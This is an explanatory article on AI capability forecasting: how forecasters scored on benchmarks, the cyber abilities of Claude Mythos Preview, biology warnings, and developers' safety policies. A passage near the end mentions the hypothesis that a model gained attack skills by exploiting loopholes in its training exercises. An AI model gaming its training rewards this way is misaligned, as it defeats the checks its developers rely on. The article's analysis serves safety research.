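In *GPT-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful", which can't be scored because it came without a test of usefulness. The post declined to give numbers, on the grounds that nobody could make an informed numerical forecast. But McAleese's forecast was at least somewhat informed. It missed by 7 points, while a forecast that GPT-4 would only match the existing record of 75.2% would have missed by 11.

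### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a forecasting contest in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MMLU and another was MATH, a set of high-school contest problems. The other two tested whether models could recognise actions in videos and identify images altered to fool them. A year later, Steinhardt registered his own predictions.

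| Forecast | Benchmark and date | Predicted | Result | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | 69.6% | 5.5 too low |
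| Hypermind, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 too low |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 69.6% | 3.4 too high |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 86.4% | 4.4 too low |

The first two results were far outside the ranges that forecasters had thought likely. But the largest miss depended on Google publishing the MATH score of its Minerva model on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

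In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) explained his reasoning while GPT-4 was still in training. The forecasting took his research group about an hour. For MMLU, he started from Chinchilla's record of 67.5%. Minerva scored about 20 points higher than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test, so a model with the strengths of both would score about 74%. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three-quarters of that pace, it would rise by 10.8 points in a year, to 85%. He got a lower estimate, 79%, when he listed possible improvements one by one, and he settled on 83%.

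He then allowed for the chance that nobody would publish a better model. He counted six record-setting language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random, the chance of a year without one is e^(−1.7), or 18%. This lowered his median to 82%.

GPT-4 set the MMLU record of 86.4%. Steinhardt had given about a one-in-three chance to a score at least that high, so the result was well within his expectations. He had predicted the best score from any developer, not GPT-4's in particular, but he made a numerical forecast and stated its uncertainty before GPT-4 had finished training.

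His forecast for MATH was slightly too high under the contest rules. The record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 with extra training. The same researchers scored about 10 points higher by using a second model to choose among many answers, but they had trained that model on data the rules excluded. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's forecasts would have been too low on both benchmarks.

Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind his forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in*. He had correctly expected bigger models to be the main reason MMLU scores rose, but had forgotten that developers would also train them on more data. He had not considered that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects, as when the improved GPT-4 received much less specialised mathematics training than Minerva.

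The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, made predictions close to Steinhardt's and did slightly better overall. The Hypermind crowd did worst. Its MMLU forecast was below 74%, the score Steinhardt thought developers could reach just by combining the strengths of two existing models. He had published this argument a month before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts.

A Hypermind participant suggested in the comments that the other forecasters were less well informed, and that the site had limited how much uncertainty they could express. This participant had not forecast on the MMLU question, having learned GPT-4's result many months before the public. Others with inside knowledge may have made forecasts anyway, so crowd forecasts from this period may not be based only on public information.

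### A tournament for experts and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

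| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single event happening after forecasters gave it a 9% probability does not prove the forecast was bad. If the four questions had been independent, the probabilities the superforecasters gave to the actual outcomes would multiply to about one in 30,000. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and anyone who misjudged that would have been wrong on all of them, so the results are better evidence of one large mistake than of four.

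Some superforecasters also seem to have been slow to follow the news. Steinhardt points out that their first forecasts for the 2024 MATH score gave only a 5% chance of exceeding 55%, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time the forecasts were due. The experts did better at this stage, possibly just because they had heard of Minerva's result.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was no evidence that the median beat the rule that extended the trend.

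Extending a trend does not always predict AI benchmark scores accurately. In July 2022, a straight line through the record scores on MATH pointed to 85% a year later. Steinhardt expected progress to slow to about 60% of its earlier pace, which gave a forecast of 71%. The actual score was 69.6%.

### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

The Forecasting Research Institute has also studied forecasts of dangerous capabilities, and found errors in both directions.

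The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach certain abilities. One was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was more than five years too late. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

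The same experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. They said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the test. Because o3 had already done so, their answers implied that the risk was already 1.5%.

The second study concerned practical work. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in 2025. Over eight weeks, they attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use the internet and the other could also use several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the median forecasts with the outcome:

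| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The forecast for the group with language models was 27%, about five times too high. If the groups were equal in size, only about five people succeeded without the models and four with them, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. However, the forecast rate would have meant about 20 successes in the group with the models.

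The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, partly because they overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

Models had reached expert level on written questions about laboratory problems, but access to models of that period did not measurably help novices do laboratory work.

After learning the result, the forecasters cut their predictions sharply. They expected a success rate of 7% if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures imply slow progress and could be an overcorrection. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

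### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people at the end of 2024 to predict the following year. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of 2025:

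| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high |

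OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened, which raised the starting score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to about 72%. Only some respondents knew this, so the forecast of 40% on FrontierMath is less impressive from those who answered late. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems and one leading model, Gemini 3 Pro. Another model might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

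The forecasting error on Cybench is the most relevant to safety. Some respondents did not extrapolate the existing trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, which might suggest that a model was dangerous. Their forecast was partly about what companies would publish, so even if they had been right about the companies, it would have been too low to warn of what models could do.

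On SWE-bench Verified, the crowd forecast a score of 88%, close to the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had forecast with a statistical method. Both were too high, as the record stopped near 81%. Respondents had argued that companies were competing on this benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. These arguments are reasonable, and Epoch AI could not fully explain why the record was not higher. Together, different models had solved 87% of the problems.

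Questions about the wider world produced larger errors. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, scaled up from the latest month to a full year, was $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly double the forecast of $16 billion. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the better figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

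They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Few had expected models to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. However, this outcome was OpenAI's judgement about its own models rather than a measurement.

The AI Digest has opened a similar survey for 2026, which nobody can score until the year is over.

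### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, then had a horizon of nearly five hours. A year later, this would reach about 17 hours at the growth rate since 2019, or about 33 at the faster rate since 2023. Cotra was unsure whether the acceleration was real, and her median was almost exactly midway between the two on a log scale.

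By early March she thought it was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though with a very wide interval, and ten months of the year remained. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. That would take about three doublings from 12 hours, or one every three and a half months. METR's trend at the time, a doubling about every four months, would have given nearly 70 hours.

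The latest evidence falls between her two forecasts. According to Faisal, the November update from Kinniment and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a human about a working week. If that corresponds to a horizon of 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and the result is at her 80th percentile, which would be an ordinary miss for a forecaster who stated her uncertainty honestly.

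The size of the miss may never be clear. If every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, as ErnestScribbler estimated, the true value behind a measured 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range includes her original median but not her revised guess.

### Which way the errors run

Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than they have overestimated them, and their largest errors have all been underestimates. Their forecasts were 38 points too low on MATH in 2022 and 20 points too low on Cybench in 2025. The largest overestimate in the tables above is 7 points.

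Some of this imbalance arises because the questions are about record scores, which can rise but not fall. A forecaster who expects modest progress can be only slightly too high if nothing happens, but far too low if someone publishes a breakthrough, as happened with the MATH forecasts the day Minerva was published. Several of the misses also share a cause. McAleese, Steinhardt and the Hypermind crowd all underestimated the MMLU record that GPT-4 set, and counting that result three times exaggerates the evidence of a general bias.

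Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, models reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, pointed out that August that the record was only 75%. It was still below 85% in December. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest expected too much progress on the altered-images benchmark, the only one of their four that measured reliability under attack.

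In virology, people underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical effects, but they underestimated its revenue, which is also a practical effect. Even a group of enthusiasts expected only half the actual revenue. Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly overestimated progress in green technology, so general pessimism about technology alone doesn't explain the low AI forecasts. They expected machines to be removing hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the real figure was about 10,000.

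When a question has no agreed test, it is harder to judge whether forecasters were too cautious or too optimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an older survey in which experts had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. Its author found it "hard and subjective" to decide when AI had first achieved each one. A generous grader would find the experts too cautious, while a strict one might find the opposite.

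Forecasters who know their past errors can correct for them, but not reliably. Steinhardt raised his 2022 forecasts partly because he had underestimated progress before, and ended up slightly too high on one benchmark and slightly too low on the other. Cotra had also tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. She overestimated it on nearly all the benchmarks in the 2025 survey, then soon became convinced that her 2026 forecasts were too low again. A fixed upward adjustment would have improved her 2026 forecasts but made her 2025 forecasts worse.

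## Dangerous capabilities: what was expected and what was found

Developers have published few forecasts of a particular model's dangerous capabilities. The two best-documented cases concern cybersecurity and biology. In early 2026, Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at breaking into software than its earlier models, but it does not seem to have published a forecast of this. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that their next models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but after testing the finished models, the companies still could not tell whether they did.

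### Why danger is harder to forecast than a score

Realistic tests of dangerous capabilities are often so hard that weaker models make no measurable progress, so their scores provide no trend for forecasting how stronger models will do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives results for CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to complete a cyber operation from start to finish. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6% and Mythos Preview 29.2%.

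Testers also get few results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. Tests with people take even longer. The virology trial with novices lasted eight weeks.

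Harm also depends on what attackers and defenders do. Suppose attackers use a model against 1,000 computers, 40% of which have an unpatched flaw, and the model succeeds against a quarter of those, causing 100 break-ins. If a better model succeeds against half, but faster patching has cut the unpatched share to 20%, there are still 100 break-ins. Predicting the number of break-ins therefore requires predicting how quickly flaws will be patched as well as the model's ability.

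### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Attackers need to be able to find a flaw and to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Epoch AI considers these two skills separately.

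*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to produce an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. This matters for forecasts of harm because it means more people could carry out an attack.

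The comparison model is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. The results below come from AISI, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues, and a later article by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
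| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Full attacks completed in "The Last Ones" | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Exploiting known flaws in varied software (ExploitGym) | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| Exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 of several hundred | 181 of 250 |

Even a perfect forecast of the CyberGym score would have given little warning of the Firefox result. Opus 4.6 could already reproduce most of the known flaws on CyberGym, so scores there had little room to rise, but it had rarely succeeded on the Firefox test.

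Part of the jump comes from strict scoring. In "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview got only six steps further on average, but that was enough to finish sometimes. Anthropic's tests on open-source software, which grade the crashes a model causes on five levels of severity, show a similar pattern. On the two lowest levels, Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. On the highest level, where the attacker takes complete control of the program's actions, the count rose from zero to ten.

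But strict scoring can't explain all of the improvement. Suppose the Firefox exploit took 20 equally difficult steps and Opus 4.6 succeeded 0.5% of the time. It would then have got each step right about 77% of the time. Mythos Preview, which succeeded 72% of the time, would have got each step right more than 98% of the time. Reducing mistakes per step to about one-fourteenth in two months would still be a large improvement.

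Almost every success in the 250 Firefox attempts used the same two flaws, so the result is narrower than the number of attempts suggests. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, scored higher without the two flaws than with them, even though removing them should have made the test harder. Because scores depend so much on which flaws the test includes, a forecaster could have been right about the underlying skill and still wrong about the score.

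AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Scores were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so they depended partly on where AISI set that limit.

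### How far ahead of the trend it was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Scores had been rising in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Someone who extended the line would have expected a model this good in about November 2026 rather than April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

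Nobody could have used this index to make a forecast before Mythos Preview came out, because some of the tests that contributed most to its result did not exist yet. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared in the following weeks. On the older Cybench test, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges Anthropic used in each of ten trials. Anthropic also found that it had been marking some correct Cybench answers as wrong, so some of its earlier models had scored better than it had reported.

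AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone. Before the announcement, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, as of November 2025, and then revised the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026. After a year, models could complete tasks 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether a new, faster trend has begun, and two models would be weak evidence for one.

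Anthropic had expected another of its trends to level off eventually. This one tracks how much money models could steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The total doubled every 1.1 months among models released before Claude Opus 4.5, and Cheng and colleagues report that it has doubled every 0.7 months since. Nobody could sensibly extend this trend for long, since a year at that rate would multiply the total by more than 100,000. The updated test contains only twelve real exploits, and Mythos Preview reproduced them all, so the trend on this test will soon have to level off even if models keep improving.

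It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations with access to the model. The count was 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

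There is some evidence that other AI models can find similar flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program, so this is only a partial comparison. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage may be that it saves people time by raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws matter.

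### What Anthropic knew, and when

Anthropic's published account begins during training, with what the system card calls "early indications" that Mythos Preview would have very strong general abilities. These worried Anthropic enough that it spent 24 hours testing an early version for harmful tendencies before staff could use it widely, which it had not done for any previous model. Staff began using the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

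According to the card, the cyber abilities came to light in testing. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* repeats what Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team of in-house attackers, told Bloomberg: "Within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different." This shows that Anthropic recognised the change quickly. Someone at the company may still have predicted it, but a prediction from before the training run is hard to find in Anthropic's publications.

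Outsiders had even less warning. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's staff were already using a model that was good at both. Anyone forecasting from the company's latest public statement would have started from a model that was no longer its best.

Anthropic's main safety policy did not provide for this outcome either. The company restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its cyber abilities, but according to a footnote in the system card, the policy did not require it to. The card's assessment under that policy focuses on chemical and biological weapons and on risks from models acting autonomously or speeding up research.

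Anthropic also tracks general ability with its own version of Epoch's index. With Mythos Preview, the recent rate of improvement was between 1.9 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Anthropic attributes the gains to research advances that its staff made without much help from AI, and it does not publish the details. A developer that knows of such an advance before a training run could in principle test it on small models and forecast its effect, but outsiders would see the effect only in the finished model.

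### Rival explanations for the jump

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview for these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, because a model that is better at repairing flaws is also better at exploiting them.

The main rival explanation, which is speculation from outside the company, is that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattack tasks by reinforcement learning. Such tasks would suit the method well because a program can check whether an attack worked, there is an enormous amount of free software to practise on, and Anthropic had already built suitable exercises for its safety tests. Large, sudden gains in a skill have also often followed training on that skill. None of this is direct evidence, and the explanation conflicts with Anthropic's statement unless "explicitly"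 is read narrowly. For instance, Anthropic could have included security repairs among ordinary programming exercises without intending to produce a model that could carry out attacks.

A third explanation, also speculative, is that the capability came from cheating during training. The essay *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* argues that heavy reinforcement learning on programming tasks was responsible, because the exercises often contain loopholes and a model rewarded for exploiting them learns to look for weaknesses in other systems too.

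The size of the jump does not show whether Anthropic trained the model directly on cyber tasks. If it had, the model's cyber scores should have moved further ahead of trend than its general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in general ability in two months, which would put the model at least four months ahead of trend. Epoch AI estimates that the model was seven months ahead in exploit writing, but the interval around that estimate starts at three months, so the two jumps could be the same size.

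Differences between versions of the model are more informative. AISI's first report covered a version that never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one that Anthropic's partners had been using since 7 April, so AISI's first results understated the capabilities of the model already in use.

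The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, since each version had only ten attempts. But Epoch AI found that across other benchmarks, the early version was about level with GPT-5.5 and the later one was well ahead. Both versions probably came from the same pre-training, though Anthropic has not confirmed this. If they did, the improvement came from post-training. Reinforcement learning could then explain much of it, whether the training was on cyber tasks or ordinary programming.

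Each explanation would require a different kind of forecast. If the skills came from general improvement, a forecaster could predict general ability first and then use a second curve to convert it into cyber ability. Other developers' models should also gain the skills when they reach the same general level, whether or not their developers intend it. The second curve would be hard to estimate, because Opus 4.6 and earlier models almost never wrote a working exploit unaided, so their results gave little indication of where the curve would start to rise.

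If direct training was the cause, general scaling laws would be the wrong tool for forecasting it. A developer that planned to train on cyberattacks could measure progress early in reinforcement learning and extend the curve. Outsiders would need to know the training plan to make a forecast. Smaller companies might also reach the same level without a model as large as Mythos Preview, by training an existing open model on similar tasks. Doing so would test the explanation, although a success would show only that direct training is sufficient, not that Anthropic used it.

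If loopholes in programming exercises were the cause, the rate at which a model cheats on its training tasks might be a useful early sign. Developers already monitor this rate for other reasons.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or by May 2027 at the latest. The forecast covers the whole industry, and scoring it would require an agreed definition of "widely available".

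### Warnings about biology

Anthropic's 2025 warnings about biology began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released early that year. The relevant threshold in its policy is the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below this threshold, but the model had improved on some proxy tasks, and Anthropic said future models might soon approach or cross the threshold.

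According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic then decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next top model, even if it had not established by that point that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them, and expected to improve them with use. They included both programs that block dangerous answers and tighter controls against theft of the model's weights.

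Anthropic released its next top model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had not found that the model had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model had not. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, improved much less and stayed far below the level of concern, so a forecast based only on release date would not have distinguished the two models.

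OpenAI issued its warning a month later in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The company expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training create biological or chemical threats. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors" of the o3 model to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) noted that the company gave no exact date.

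About a month later, in July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. But the *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in the way the High threshold describes. OpenAI made the same decision about GPT-5's reasoning model and described it in nearly the same words.

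OpenAI forecast that models would reach a level of ability, and soon afterwards it decided to act as if one had. That decision doesn't confirm that the forecast was right, and OpenAI made the forecast, ran the tests and decided the result itself. The warning may also have owed more to testing than to foresight, since OpenAI was running its biology tests during training and released ChatGPT agent only weeks after the warning. The warning gave the company and its partners some time to prepare, but it probably wasn't a forecast from before the training run.

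Later evidence has not shown whether the models were dangerous. The trial with novices found no significant benefit from language models of that period, but it was too small to settle the question.

Nearly a year after Opus 4, the Mythos Preview system card still calls it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes Anthropic's threshold for help with known weapons. Mythos Preview could save even experts substantial time and was good at combining published knowledge. It was weaker at judging which plans were feasible, and when biologists with doctorates used it to plan a catastrophic scenario, every plan had critical shortcomings. On one automated test, it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic applied strong safeguards anyway. Nobody can properly score a forecast made before training if the developer cannot tell whether the finished model passes the threshold.

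### Forecasts and precautions

A forecast gives the probability that something will happen, and later events can count against it. A precaution is a decision made before anyone knows whether a danger is real, so it can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. Buying fire insurance, for example, is not a mistake just because the house never burns down.

In an invented example, the loss from leaving extra safeguards off a model that needs them is 50 times the expense of applying them. The safeguards are then worth applying if the chance that the model needs them is above 2%. A developer that applies them might therefore put that chance at 3% or at 90%. An outsider can't tell which from the decision alone, and so can't judge whether the developer forecasts well.

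Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 did rest on a loose forecast that the next models might come close to the company's threshold. Opus 4 came close enough that Anthropic could not rule the danger out. This modest success was useful because the safeguards took time to build. But "might" is compatible with almost any result. A better forecast would give a probability, before training, that the model will cross the threshold, and would name the tests that will decide it. Someone other than the developer would judge the answers.

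The two cases also show why precautions alone are not enough, since a developer can take them only against dangers it has thought to look for. Anthropic could prepare for biology because it had named the danger in advance and could see scores rising on related tasks. In cybersecurity, the tests that could have revealed the approaching danger were either too easy or not yet built.

Forecasting gets easier once the model exists. Jones and colleagues' method estimates how often a model will give rare harmful answers from a small sample of queries, and could be used to predict how often safeguards will fail when millions of people use the model. It cannot determine whether a harmful answer would enable a novice to do anything dangerous, and it comes too late to affect the training run.

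Two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of independent experts wrote for governments, concluded that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. It also concluded that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

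## What developers and laws require before training starts

Companies' safety policies and AI laws show how far institutions trust capability forecasts, because they set out what a developer must do before training and what can wait until there is a model to test. Very few require developers to forecast a model's abilities before starting a training run. Most rely on the amount of compute, which the developer knows in advance, or on tests that can be run only once a model exists.

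### Anthropic's safety buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on forecasting more than later versions do. It set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. To detect when its models were approaching a level, the company would test them each time their effective compute grew fourfold, even during a training run, and otherwise every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra compute, so tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency multiplies it by nine.

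Anthropic also wanted a buffer, so its tests had to raise the alarm while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. Suppose the ability appears at 60 units of effective compute, so the alarm should sound at 10. A model that doesn't set off the alarm at 9 units will be tested again at 36, which is still short of 60. But if the testers have misjudged the distance and the alarm sounds only at 20, a model can be cleared at 19 units and reach 76 before its next test. The buffer therefore depended on an accurate forecast of how much compute separated the proxy task from the dangerous ability.

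Anthropic could not make that forecast with any confidence. According to its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had used observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The second version of the policy replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had left teams too little time to improve their methods. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below.

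By 2026 Anthropic had trouble judging even its finished models. In its February announcement of version 3, the company wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

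Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets no compute interval and does not require the company to forecast a model's abilities before a training run. The company now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, mainly about models it has already deployed. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development.

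Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic says it weakened its original promise because if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones determine how fast AI development moves.

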